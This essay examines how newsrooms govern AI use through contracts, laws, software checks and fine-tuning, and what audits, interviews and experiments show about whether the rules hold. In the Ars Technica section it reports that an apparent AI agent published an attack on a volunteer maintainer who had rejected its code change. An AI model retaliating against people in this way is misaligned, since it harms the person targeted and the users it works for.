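Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed or vetoed the bill as of October 1, 2026, and she has until December 31 to decide. She has signed a law requiring advertisers to label AI-generated performers, although Rottman notes that advertising has less constitutional protection than journalism. But on November 20 she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. In *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, Campbell (2026) quotes her objection to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". The FAIR News Act covers fewer businesses than the vetoed bill, but it interferes more directly with the press.

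Rottman does not oppose all regulation of AI. He suggests that legislators make sure state action does not interfere with collective bargaining, which would leave the detailed rules to newsrooms and their unions.

### Whether binding rules stop useful experiments

Publishers and their allies reply that binding rules slow useful experiments and lock in definitions that will soon be out of date. R Street argues that small newsrooms facing fines and an unclear threshold will either label everything or give up AI tools, which they use to cover council meetings and public records they might otherwise miss. National outlets, by contrast, can afford compliance departments. Politico's leaders made a similar case after losing the arbitration, telling staff that "we must adapt quickly" and calling this "a moment for experimentation and creativity".

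The Politico record only partly supports the complaint about delay. The 60 days' notice need not have prevented the use of AI at the 2024 convention, since parties schedule conventions many months ahead. Bargaining could have taken longer, but under US labour law a duty to bargain in good faith does not require either side to agree, so the clause gave the union no general veto. Enforcement was far slower than the launch, so if anything the contract was slow to stop a bad product. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and Report-Builder seems to have stayed available until the settlement in May 2026, 21 months later.

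The requirement for human oversight was a more serious obstacle. An editor could have read each live summary before it appeared, with some delay. But Report-Builder wrote reports for individual subscribers on request, and having a person check every one would have turned an instant service into something closer to a research desk. A strict reading of the clause comes close to banning such a product. Publishers can reasonably argue that this reading also rules out a better version, one that makes few errors and that editors check by sampling.

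The case gives less support to the worry about frozen definitions. Politico's contract named no specific software, yet it applied to a tool that the company launched the year after ratification. The general wording did lead to a long argument about what it covered. A contract that listed specific products would have been easier to apply, but it would not have covered Report-Builder unless somebody had thought of it in 2024. Referring to the outlet's own standards is a useful compromise, because editors can update the Stylebook without reopening the contract. But it also lets management weaken the rule, unless the contract limits such changes.

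One dispute can't show how many worthwhile tools other publishers have abandoned because of a contract or a proposed law, and the public accounts of this one don't establish that subscribers found Report-Builder valuable enough to outweigh its errors. But Politico could have done much of the experiment it wanted without publishing the results. It could have run Report-Builder privately on topics its reporters knew well, asked them to count the mistakes, and brought the findings to the union before selling any reports.

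## The view that editorial values should be built into the software

The union complained that a live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's Stylebook bars. A search for barred phrases would have caught it in a fraction of a second. Failures like this are the best argument for building editorial values into the software, so that a rule applies before an editor sees the text, and even if no editor does.

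A staff policy influences journalists because they read it, but it has no effect on a model until someone turns it into instructions, checks or training. Until then, the model writes the way its maker trained it to. Danijela Horak, head of AI research at the BBC's research and development department, told an industry event that Broadcast covered that the style, tone and vocabulary of commercial text tools were "monolithic". She said any such tool the BBC used would have to embody the BBC's own values and voice.

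The argument gets stronger as the amount of text grows. *How dmg media is building an AI 'foundational layer' for the newsroom* (Henriksson, 2026) reports that social media teams at dmg media, which publishes the Daily Mail, use an AI tool to create more than 300 items a day. Editors review the items before posting them. If the tool kept spelling out numbers that house style puts in figures, editors would have to correct the same mistake all day unless a developer fixed the tool.

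Software is also better suited to finding bias that shows up only across many articles. James Fletcher of the BBC gave the Reuters Institute the example of pronouns in 10,000 translated texts, which a program could count overnight.

The BBC and dmg media still require people to review what their tools write, so in practice the disagreement with editors who rely on human judgement is mostly about how much the software should do before a person reads the text.

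### From a written instruction to a retrained model

The simplest method is to put instructions in the prompt, the text a model receives with each request. The BBC does this for its summary tool, At a Glance. Its journalists use a single approved prompt and edit every result, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). Editors can include almost anything they can put into words, and they can change the prompt in minutes. But a model usually follows instructions, not always, and editors can't tell from the prompt when it has failed.

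A prompt can also include preferences inferred from editors' corrections. The prompts in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) give a model its own summary alongside a user's revised version and ask it to infer what the user prefers, for example in sentence length, formality or figurative language. The resulting list goes into the prompt for the next summary. Editors then don't have to describe tastes they have never put into words. But the model can infer the wrong preference, because an editor who cuts a qualification to fit a small space may appear to dislike qualifications.

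A stylebook can have hundreds of entries, most of them irrelevant to any one sentence, so *retrieval* adds a search that finds the entries that apply and gives the model only those. ASBPE's *Bloomberg Law Testing AI-Powered Stylebook Assistant* (2024) describes a similar system that Bloomberg Law, a legal news service, was testing. A model checked each sentence of an article against the newsroom's more than 250 style rules. If a rule applied, the model used that rule, which staff had written as a separate prompt, to suggest an edit. In one example, it removed the quotation marks a reporter had put around "Big Four firms", the usual name for four large accounting companies. Editors can update one entry without changing the others, but the model can still miss the right entry or misapply it.

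A third of dmg media's newsroom uses a similar assistant. Chris Clemo, the company's director of innovation, told Henriksson that it is very hard to get journalists on three continents to follow one style guide. Clemo said the assistant handles things like percentage symbols and when to spell out numbers. A much simpler program could enforce many rules of that kind.

An automatic rule check is ordinary code that searches a text for a pattern and flags or corrects each match. It always produces the same result for the same text. The Guardian has a style checker called Typerighter, and the BBC has built one that covers more than 1,200 style rules. A University of Edinburgh blog post describes an attempt to plan a similar tool for the university's style guide. Its writer went through the guide rule by rule and concluded that language and tone would need a more complex tool. Exceptions are also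 difficult for code. A report on a campaign speech might have to quote a candidate who said "criminal migrants", so the check should send the phrase to an editor instead of deleting it.

A second model can check a draft against standards that a word search can't, such as "Every sentence must have support in the source". A word search fails here because a faithful summary often uses different words from the original. The model receives the draft, the source material and the written standard, and reports whether the draft meets the standard. But it can also be wrong, as Axios found in its tests, so a newsroom should try it on drafts that editors have already marked and count how often its verdicts differ from theirs.

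Unlike all these methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself, through further training on chosen examples. State Library Victoria's *Fine-tuning* gives the example of a general model that learns from heritage descriptions to write in a consistent style. A newsroom could use pairs of raw reports and finished articles, and the model would pick up habits of structure and tone that no stylebook records. The library warns that fine-tuning can also amplify problems in the new training data. For example, an archive full of terms that the stylebook has since dropped would teach the model to use them.

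Two kinds of further training deal with values more directly. In *preference learning*, editors compare two drafts of the same story and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write like the chosen drafts. In *constitutional alignment*, written principles replace many of the editors' choices. A model writes a draft, criticizes it against a principle such as "do not present an allegation as fact", and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewrites. They can also have a model choose between pairs of drafts according to the principles, and train on those choices.

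Preference learning can capture a judgement that editors cannot explain. Constitutional alignment requires them to write it down, as the encyclopedia editors in *Editorial Alignment* (2026) tried to do in workshops. Colleagues can then read the principle and object to it. A vague principle causes the same problem here as in a staff policy. If the principle is only "be fair", the model's existing tendencies will largely determine what that means.

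Training changes a model more deeply than a rule check does, but it gives less certainty about any single article. A fine-tuned model can write in perfect house style and still invent a name, whereas a simple text search will find every instance of a banned phrase that is spelled as expected. A newsroom that can afford to train a model therefore still needs simple checks.

### Checking that quotations match the source

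Suppose a local newspaper wants a tool that turns transcripts of council meetings into short reports, and the paper's firmest rule is that direct quotations must match the source. The newspaper can state the rule in one sentence of the prompt, and the model will usually follow it. Retrieval could add the stylebook's entry on quotations, which might explain whether a reporter may remove an "um" or correct a speaker's grammar.

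Fine-tuning could make matters worse if the training examples were finished articles without their transcripts, because the model would learn that a good report contains lively quotations but not that each one needs a source. Pairing every article with its transcript would reduce that risk, but it would not guarantee that any new quotation was real.

A rule check can give something close to one:

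1. Find every passage in the draft that stands between quotation marks.
2. Ignore trivial differences, such as curly and straight quotation marks or extra spaces.
3. Search the transcript for exactly those words.
4. Confirm that the transcript attributes them to the speaker named in the draft.
5. Hold the story for an editor if any passage fails.

AI-assisted reporters at Newsquest, a British local newspaper group, use a tool that rewrites press releases as stories. Press Gazette reports that they have to check the facts and quotes in the output themselves. Since the reporter has already pasted the press release into the tool, a program could immediately compare the quotes with the original, leaving the reporter more time to check the facts.

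The check would raise some false alarms. Quotation marks also appear around film titles and nicknames, and a quotation with an ellipsis won't match unless the program compares each part separately. A translated quotation can never match word for word, so someone who knows both languages has to compare it with the original. Errors in the transcript are a more serious problem. If transcription software heard "can" when the speaker said "can't", the quotation will match the transcript and still be wrong, and only a person who listens to the recording is likely to notice.

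But even a perfect match can mislead. If a councillor told the meeting, "I support the bypass, but only if the county pays for noise barriers," a draft could quote her as saying "I support the bypass". Every word is hers, so the draft would pass all five steps, but readers would misunderstand her position.

A second model could flag any quotation that stops just before a "but". This would be useful, though the model would also flag omissions that hardly matter. If the councillor had gone on to say "but I've never liked the name", leaving that out would harm nobody. To tell which omissions matter, someone has to decide what the story is about and what readers will conclude from it, and experienced editors can disagree about both. The software can make the decision easier by displaying each quotation next to the full passage it came from.

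### The BBC's own model

The BBC has gone further than most newsrooms by training its own model. Reuters' *Britain’s BBC considers building in-house AI model* reported that the corporation was considering developing a language model from its text archives, with output available only to the BBC. *Move over, Black Mirror* (Flatt, 2024) reported that by April 2024 Horak's team had for "a very long time" been using the BBC's own data to fine-tune an open-source model, which outsiders can download and modify.

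The researchers first explored how easy it was to tell text from commercial models apart from the BBC's own. They then trained models on millions of BBC articles and found what Horak called "a distinct difference". In *Q&A with Peter Archer* (Borchardt, 2025), Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, said the model "reflects the BBC style and standards" and called the approach "constitutional AI". That suggests the BBC's written editorial guidelines play a part in the training alongside its archive. Archer did not explain which principles the BBC uses or how it applies them in training.

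The model's best-known use is in Style Assist, the tool that rewrites local stories. These come from the Local Democracy Reporting Service, through which the BBC pays for reporters at local news organizations. The reporters don't write in BBC style, and Horak said the BBC had the staff to rewrite only about 10% of their copy. When a report enters the BBC's content system, the model reformats it and a senior journalist then checks it for accuracy and clarity. BBC Wales and teams in the east of England tested the tool first.

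Rewriting time reportedly fell to less than a sixth of what it was. If that figure includes the senior journalist's check, the same staff could handle at least six times as many stories, or around 60% of the copy. That would benefit towns whose council news rarely reached the BBC.

Later in 2025 Natalie Malinarich, the BBC's director of growth, innovation and AI, told a conference that the pilot had been "very successful". ResponseSource's *Cowriter or assistant?* (2025) reports that the BBC was about to build the tool into the software its journalists use to write and publish. Malinarich said that the model also makes suggestions and flags issues, and that its accuracy rates were "quite high", but she gave no figure.

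The BBC has reviewed 2,400 AI-generated sentences to see whether the source supported them. A percentage from such a review would need some explanation, because a low error rate per sentence can still mean many faulty stories. If 1% of sentences lacked support and the errors fell at random, about 14% of 15-sentence stories would contain at least one. This kind of review also can't detect what the model left out.

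Training a model to sound like the BBC also removes the awkward phrasing that might have alerted the senior journalist to a mistake, so it is even more important to compare each rewrite with the reporter's original.

### Vox's Style and Standards Bot

The style and standards editor at the US news site Vox built something much simpler, a chatbot that answers colleagues' questions about the site's rules, such as how to format a headline or whether a term is acceptable. OpenAI's *Vox gives every journalist a first stop for style and standards questions* (2026) describes the bot. The account is partly advertising, since OpenAI sells the version of ChatGPT that the bot runs on, and it gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. It is still useful because it sets out the bot's instructions more exactly than most newsrooms set out their AI policies.

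The bot has to look first in Vox's own guidance, which includes a style guide, a standards guide and documents on subjects such as elections and violence. If Vox has no rule, the bot can use the Associated Press stylebook. Each answer should identify its source. If the approved sources contain no answer, the bot should say so instead of inventing a rule. It refers unclear or delicate questions to the style and standards team.

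These instructions cover the five questions for a specification well. When a colleague asks a question, the bot must answer from a named source. The style and standards team is responsible for the bot. The bot declines requests to edit or fact-check a whole story, because they are outside its job, and offers to answer a narrower question. The team regularly tests the bot on common questions to detect failures, and corrects mistakes.

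The order of sources also settles conflicts between Vox's rules and AP's in advance, since Vox's take priority. But the account does not rank Vox's own documents. If the style guide accepted a term that the elections guidance advised against, the bot would need another rule, perhaps that the more specific document takes priority. Human copy editors face the same conflict, but they can remember which document is newer or ask whoever wrote it.

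The instruction to admit when no rule exists may be the most valuable and the hardest to enforce, because an invented style rule would sound just like a real one. Vox could test for this by asking about terms that aren't in any of its documents. The requirement to name a source also helps, because a journalist who doubts an answer can look up the entry.

The bot's output is limited to what the team has already written. It makes existing rules easier to find, and stories still go through Vox's normal copy editing and fact-checking. The style guide tells staff that the bot "doesn't replace judgment".

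### Values in recommendations and data

Software also decides which articles readers see. The Danish publisher JP/Politikens worked on this with university researchers from October 2020 to June 2024, and their final report introduced a Values Compass that sorts values into four groups. Reader values include autonomy, business values cover the effect on revenue, technical values include accuracy and robustness, and journalistic values are those that any newsroom follows. A publisher defines its general purpose, then connects that purpose to the values before it starts to develop a tool.

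On its own, the compass is a way to organize a discussion, and two publishers could use it and still build opposite products. JP/Politikens built specific limits into its recommender, the program that chooses articles for each reader. Kasper Lindskow, the group's head of AI, describes them in the Reuters Institute's *These Nordic newsrooms pioneered AI independently of Big Tech*. The recommender tries to predict what readers will find interesting, but it may not use signals about the emotions an article provokes. The team had already built models to measure those emotions. The recommender also can't recommend some types of article, such as violent crime, and it can serve only a limited number on certain topics.

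A developer can check each of these limits in the code, which makes them far more exact than a promise to balance reader interest with journalistic values. Someone still has to make editorial decisions, such as whether a story about sentencing reform that opens with a murder counts as violent crime. The ban on emotional signals may also achieve less than it seems to, because readers often click on articles that make them angry, and a program that learns from their clicks could come to favour those articles without measuring anger.

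Lindskow had a different experience with Magna, the group's writing tool. When strict prompts tied the model to supplied material, getting the tone right and finding the angle each newspaper would typically take were harder than avoiding factual errors. Magna can adapt a text to a title's writing guidelines, but the group does not intend the drafts to be publishable as they stand.

The News Atom puts editorial values into the data instead. Sannuta Raghu, who heads AI at the Indian news site Scroll, developed it during a fellowship at the Reuters Institute. It labels each part of a news story, down to the sentence, with where it came from, who said it and in what context. In an ordinary article, "the company knew about the leak" might be an allegation whose source appears two paragraphs earlier, and a summarizing tool could easily repeat the sentence without the source. If the sentence were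 labeled, a program could block any summary that left the source out.

Raghu told the Reuters Institute that restructuring data in this way is "sort of a governance directive in itself", because it determines how a newsroom stores and looks at its journalism. But labelling every sentence by hand would take a lot of time, and a model that labelled them automatically could attach an allegation to the wrong person.

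Labels could also help after an article leaves the newsroom, when the newsroom's prompts and checks no longer apply. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) cites a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, partly because of faulty sourcing. Attribution that stays attached to each sentence could reduce that error, but only if the companies that make the assistants use it. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is exploring whether the News Atom could become a standard. Those companies would find a shared standard easier to adopt than a separate format from every publisher.

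### Who can build it and who can switch it off

The stronger methods are expensive. The JP/Politikens project had a team of about 17, lasted nearly four years and received money from a state-owned fund. Lindskow says that some generative models need such massive resources that publishers can't build them. By contrast, Vox's editor needed no help from the site's product team, and a programmer could write a basic quotation check in a few days. Small newsrooms can therefore use the methods that best enforce exact rules, while training a model in an outlet's own voice remains largely a project for big organizations.

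A newsroom that relies on a third-party model also has to keep testing its instructions, because the model's maker can release a new version in place of the old one, and the same instructions may work less well on it. Vox's habit of repeating common questions takes little effort and can reveal such changes.

Building a rule into software also gives the person who writes it a lot of power. A mistaken rule in a shared tool can spoil every story that passes through it until someone notices, while a reporter who misunderstands the stylebook spoils only a few. The person who sets the limit on crime stories or writes the approved prompt is making editorial policy, even if their job title is engineer. Vox avoided much of this problem by having the editor responsible for the guidance build the bot. Larger projects need a named editor to approve each rule and a record of every change.

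Software also doesn't bind the publisher that owns it. Politico could have installed a search for banned phrases and then turned it off on the night of the convention because it slowed the feed. Journalists who want such a check to stay on would need a promise that management can't withdraw by itself, such as a union contract clause that forbids publishing AI text that hasn't passed the check.

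## Whether the rules hold in daily work

A contract clause that keeps a check in place helps readers only if the check catches mistakes. People who favour judgement, binding rules or software make different assumptions about whether a written policy changes what a newspaper publishes, and about how often a person reviewing AI output notices mistakes. The evidence so far consists of audits of published articles, interviews, a few public failures and psychology experiments.

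### An audit of 186,000 articles

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% mixed, meaning some passages looked human and others looked like AI. So about 9% of the articles probably contained text from a model.

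The result depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram, and two of its developers co-wrote the paper. The company reports that Pangram wrongly flags about one human-written news article in 100,000 (0.001%), while outside researchers measured a rate of 0.08%. The team also ran it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly any columnist could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five (0.1%). At that rate, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms, too few to explain the total.

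Results from a rival detector, GPTZero, differed more often. The researchers gave it 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and it classed 108 of them as human. If GPTZero was right about all 108 and the same proportion held for every flagged article, the true share would be about 7%. Pangram probably missed some AI text too, so 9% could instead be too low.

AI text was much more common in some newspapers than in others. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. A minority of small papers with very high shares raises the average for that group, so the average doesn't show that local papers in general rely on AI. The median share was 2.9% at the smaller papers and 1.8% at the larger ones, and a rank-based test found no significant difference between the two groups.

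The shares also varied by owner. They were above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but below 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post. Pangram flagged 81% of weather reports at Advance Publications, which discloses that it uses AI for them.

Russell and colleagues suggest that large national newspapers enforce stricter limits on automation. That is plausible, but large newspapers also have more reporters and copy editors, so they need AI text less. A better test of the policies would compare the same newspapers before and after they adopted them.

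Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, found a similar pattern with other detectors. They examined more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to late 2024 and counted an article as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors flagged it. After ChatGPT's release, the share of opinion articles counted as AI-written rose about tenfold at local outlets and much less at major ones.

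The opinion pages of the three national papers in the American audit offer a better clue to whether the rules hold. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, but only 0.7% of news articles. Most of the writers of the flagged opinion articles were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Pangram flagged less than 0.5% of articles by veteran columnists.

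Guests write for the same readers as the columnists, but they haven't had the newsroom's training and the newspaper can't fire them. So the gap is some evidence that working under a newsroom's rules makes a difference. It isn't proof, because a senator's column may come from an aide who drafts everything with AI. Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors to declare their use of AI when they submit an article.

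### What a detector cannot show

To find out what readers knew, the researchers examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven articles disclosed any use of AI. But 186 of the newspapers had no public AI policy, 12 had one that allowed AI, and two had one that banned it. The headline figures therefore don't show that hundreds of newspapers were breaking their own rules, since most of those in the sample had no public policy to break. The result is better evidence of how many newspapers lack published rules than of how well such rules work.

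Even the two newspapers with a ban are uncertain cases. If one in a thousand human-written articles is wrongly flagged as AI-written, about two of the 200 flagged articles would be human-written, and nobody can tell which.

The finished text alone doesn't show whether the other articles broke a rule. If Pangram labels an article "mixed", the reporter may have asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar of three paragraphs, which many outlets allow, or to write them from a press release, which some forbid. An editor may have compared every line with the reporter's notes or published the article unread. The outlet may also have an internal policy that outsiders have never seen.

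A detector also can't show whether a reporter uploaded a confidential document or reworded a wrong AI summary they had read as background. And the AI text in an article may come from outside the newsroom. In one article that Pangram classed as human-written, a quotation about a school grant looked AI-generated, probably because the person quoted had used AI to write the statement.

Accuracy is easier to test, because a false statement breaks an accuracy rule whether a person or a machine wrote it. The researchers checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. The errors included wrong statistics, wrong dates and quotations that did not appear in the meeting transcript. In an article about its own history, one newspaper claimed to publish in print five days a week,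 when it did so twice a week. Anyone who worked there could have corrected that, so either nobody read the article before publication or somebody read it carelessly.

AI may not have caused all the extra errors, since AI articles were most common at certain small newspapers, which may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes of any kind. Still, the gap is very large. Most newsroom policies rely on a person to catch these claims, and in 41 of 100 articles, either nobody checked them or the check failed.

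### Four Norwegian newsrooms during an election

Interviews can reveal some of what a detector misses. In *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) followed Norway's four largest news organizations, the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the tabloids VG and Dagbladet, through the 2025 parliamentary election. They held 13 interviews with nine managers and journalists between January and November. They chose an election because newsrooms are especially careful then, so a mistake that gets through during a campaign would probably get through in an ordinary week. Reisjå was on leave from a job as a journalist at NRK, which helped with access but created a risk of bias that the researchers acknowledge.

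All four outlets had trained their staff and required a person to approve AI content before publication. In January, managers at TV2, VG and Dagbladet expected to offer chatbots that would answer voters' questions. The two broadcasters also hired companies to build tools for checking politicians' claims during live debates. By the autumn, the outlets had dropped nearly all of these plans. The chatbots weren't accurate enough, and test readers showed little interest in them. The fact-checking tool failed to identify the three claims worth checking among some 300 in a debate. This is good evidence of editorial judgement, because the managers tested the tools and did not release them when they fell short.

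The labelling rules held up less well. In January all four outlets required clear labels on AI-assisted content. In June VG replaced its rule that AI-generated content "must be labelled clearly" with a vaguer promise of clear information about how AI is part of its journalism. Dagbladet stopped labelling AI-assisted stories. Its AI manager said this was because AI was now involved in so many parts of the writing. By the campaign, both outlets instead had a link to general information about AI at the foot of every article.

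Daily work in these newsrooms changed the policy at least as much as it was changed by it. VG also wanted 80% of its journalists to use AI, and told them to run any new idea through an AI service before discussing it with a colleague. A strict labelling rule would have required labels on much of the newspaper.

The clearest test of human review came from the quizzes that tell voters which party is closest to their views. For the first time, journalists used AI to help make the quizzes, and none carried an AI label. Users completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times and VG's 2.2 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

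TV2 gave the job to a student intern, who used AI tools to find and summarize the parties' positions. She asked the tool more questions when an answer looked wrong to her, but not always when it looked right. Four or five errors got into the quiz. She also missed a loaded phrase in one question, "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. When she sent the quiz round for comments, an economics journalist recognized the phrase, and the intern took it out.

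The intern and the economics journalist would both satisfy a policy that requires "a person" to approve the output, but only the journalist knew the politics of the wealth tax. Requiring a reviewer who knows the subject would be more useful.

Dagbladet's quiz maker put the same question to two AI systems and checked the facts where their answers differed. This catches some errors, but two models can easily make the same mistake. Colleagues also checked his quiz, but he didn't know whether they had used AI to do it.

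The most experienced quiz maker in the study, who worked at NRK, used AI the least. He gave up on it because correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the work himself. NRK had planned a bigger quiz than usual because it expected AI to save time, so he was left with "an insane amount of work".

Reisjå and Løvlie use these cases to warn of a general problem, which they call a Catch-22. Newsrooms need experts to catch AI's errors, but journalists become experts by doing the work that AI is taking over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983. Dodds and colleagues, who described "controlled change" in Dutch newsrooms, saw AI there as supplementing journalists' expertise, whereas TV2 partly used AI to replace it.

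The study can't show that Norwegian journalists have become less skilled, because that would take years to measure. It also didn't count errors in the quizzes journalists made by hand for earlier elections, so the 2025 quizzes may have been no worse. The warning is still reasonable, because an intern who learns the party programmes from AI summaries will be less able to correct a later intern's quiz.

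### The false quotations at Ars Technica

Audrey Korte said the Wisconsin State Journal had given her no written AI policy. Ars Technica had one when it published invented quotations on February 13, 2026.

The Ars Technica story was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The story attributed quotes to Shambaugh's blog, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that they did not appear there. Shambaugh said he had never spoken to Ars Technica.

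Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the story with one other reporter, took full responsibility. According to his explanation, relayed in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep when he tried an experimental AI tool for extracting exact passages from source material for his outline. The tool failed, so he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. He mistook it for the original and did not compare it with the blog. Ars Technica took the story down, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologized on February 15. Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, had lost his job by the end of the month.

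The rule at the time, which Fisher restated in Ars Technica's published note, allowed AI-generated material only if it was clearly labelled and served as a demonstration. The false quotations broke that rule, but Edwards could not have noticed this from the rule itself, because he thought the sentences were Shambaugh's. A ban on a kind of content is hard to follow for someone who is wrong about where it came from.

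The site's present ban on using AI to extract material for attribution is better in this respect, because reporters know when they are opening an extraction tool. It would have forbidden the first step Edwards took, but a sick reporter in a hurry still has to remember it. An instruction to compare every quotation with its source has the same weakness, and Edwards surely knew he should do that.

A second check would have been more reliable. Shambaugh's blog was public, so an automatic quotation check would have found within seconds that the words were missing, and an editor could have found this by hand in a few minutes. Of the rules discussed so far, the one most likely to have prevented the error is a requirement that someone or something other than the reporter check every quotation against its source before publication.

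The case counts against the view that trained people need few rules, because Edwards reported on AI and knew that it tends to invent things. His dismissal shows that a newsroom can enforce a policy against a reporter, but the threat of dismissal did not stop the story from reaching readers that Friday.

Checking quotations against a text would have helped less at El Espectador, the Colombian newspaper where an intern used AI to invent both sources and quotations. An editor would have had to ask for a recording or call the person quoted.

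Few editors have time to ask for proof of the interviews in every story, but they don't need to. If an editor checks one article in ten at random, and a reporter files 20 articles with invented sources, the chance of catching at least one is about 88%. Reporters who know about the spot checks also have a good reason not to invent sources.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post released Your Personal Podcast even though its reviewers had caught errors in it. The product uses AI to turn the newspaper's journalism into an audio briefing on topics the listener chooses. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, a report for the news site Semafor, describes the company's internal review of its tests. Testers marked each script pass or fail, and those from the newsroom judged whether it was publishable. In three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed.

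The figures are so high partly because the company wanted a full list of problems and told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. Some of the problems were probably much less serious than an invented quotation. But even if half the failures in the best round were only precautionary, about a third of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much. The product team nevertheless recommended releasing the podcasts with a warning that they could contain errors.

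*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff had found misattributed and invented quotations within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch in December 2025. The podcasts also added commentary, for example by presenting a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Karen Pensiero, the newspaper's head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". In TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, a spokesperson defended the release as a beta, a version that users try while developers are still improving it.

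Beta releases make sense for most software because users notice when an app crashes and can report it. But a listener can't tell that a fluent quotation is false, and the people who could tell had already reported the problem to the company.

As with Politico's AI products, the Post's newsroom standards did not decide what the company released. The Post lacked a rule about launches, such as a maximum failure rate that the product team could not waive. The audit of American newspapers would not have detected the problem, because it covered written articles, and the Post's owner had one of the lowest shares of AI text in the sample.

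### Why people accept wrong answers

The Post's testers were looking for faults, but most people who use AI at work are trying to finish a task. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how such users behave when the AI is wrong. It defines *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. Someone who uses a calculator for a sum, by contrast, still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense.

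Participants answered seven questions from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. Some participants could consult ChatGPT in a window beside the questions. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

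The first study had 359 participants. Those with access to the AI consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100) than people who worked alone (65). Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the AI's answers were wrong.

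The 80% figure somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have thought of the tempting answer on their own. The better measure is how often people were right with and without the AI. The table shows this for the first study and for the third, which tested whether money and feedback made people more careful.

| Share of correct answers | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave a wrong answer |
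|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first study, accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower when the AI gave a wrong answer than when people worked alone. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice was nearly 40 points. Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions, was 0.81, and researchers usually count anything above 0.8 as large. Across all three studies, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the AI was right.

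The second study gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Time pressure lowered accuracy with or without the AI, but it did not clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They did so about three quarters of the time, whether or not they had the time limit. Giving reviewers more time might therefore, on its own, help less than editors hope.

In the third study, which had 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the AI's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but still followed more than half of it. They also did much better without the AI, so a wrong answer from it still lowered their scores by nearly 19 points.

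The participants in these experiments weren't journalists, they had no source documents to consult, and about half of the AI's answers were wrong. A reviewer who has the original report ought to do better. But the participants could find errors by reasoning about a short puzzle, and reasoning alone may not expose an invented quotation, because it can be logical and still be false. Although the experiments don't provide an error rate for newsrooms, they show that human review is weak protection if the reviewer starts from the AI's answer.

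The third study also suggests a remedy. Newsroom reviewers seldom learn what they missed unless a reader complains. An editor could occasionally plant an error in a practice draft and afterwards tell the reviewer whether they caught it. This would give reviewers the feedback that helped in the experiment and give the newsroom a measure of how well its human review works. However, the researchers tested feedback and payment together, so feedback alone might help less.

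### How much one person can review

Sannuta Raghu of Scroll told the Reuters Institute that staff now have to go over AI-assisted work with a "fine-tooth comb", including work they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. This was tiring them, so Scroll limited how much AI-assisted output it expects them to review. Raghu gave no figure for the limits and no evidence yet that they reduce errors.

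Newsrooms need some limit on how much AI-assisted work each editor reviews. At two minutes per item, one editor would need at least ten hours to review the 300 or more items that dmg media's social media teams create with AI every day. A newsroom that sets a limit has to publish less AI-assisted work, hire more reviewers or publish some items unread, and making that choice openly is better than leaving it to whoever is on shift. Few policies address the question, because a rule that a person must check everything seems sufficient.

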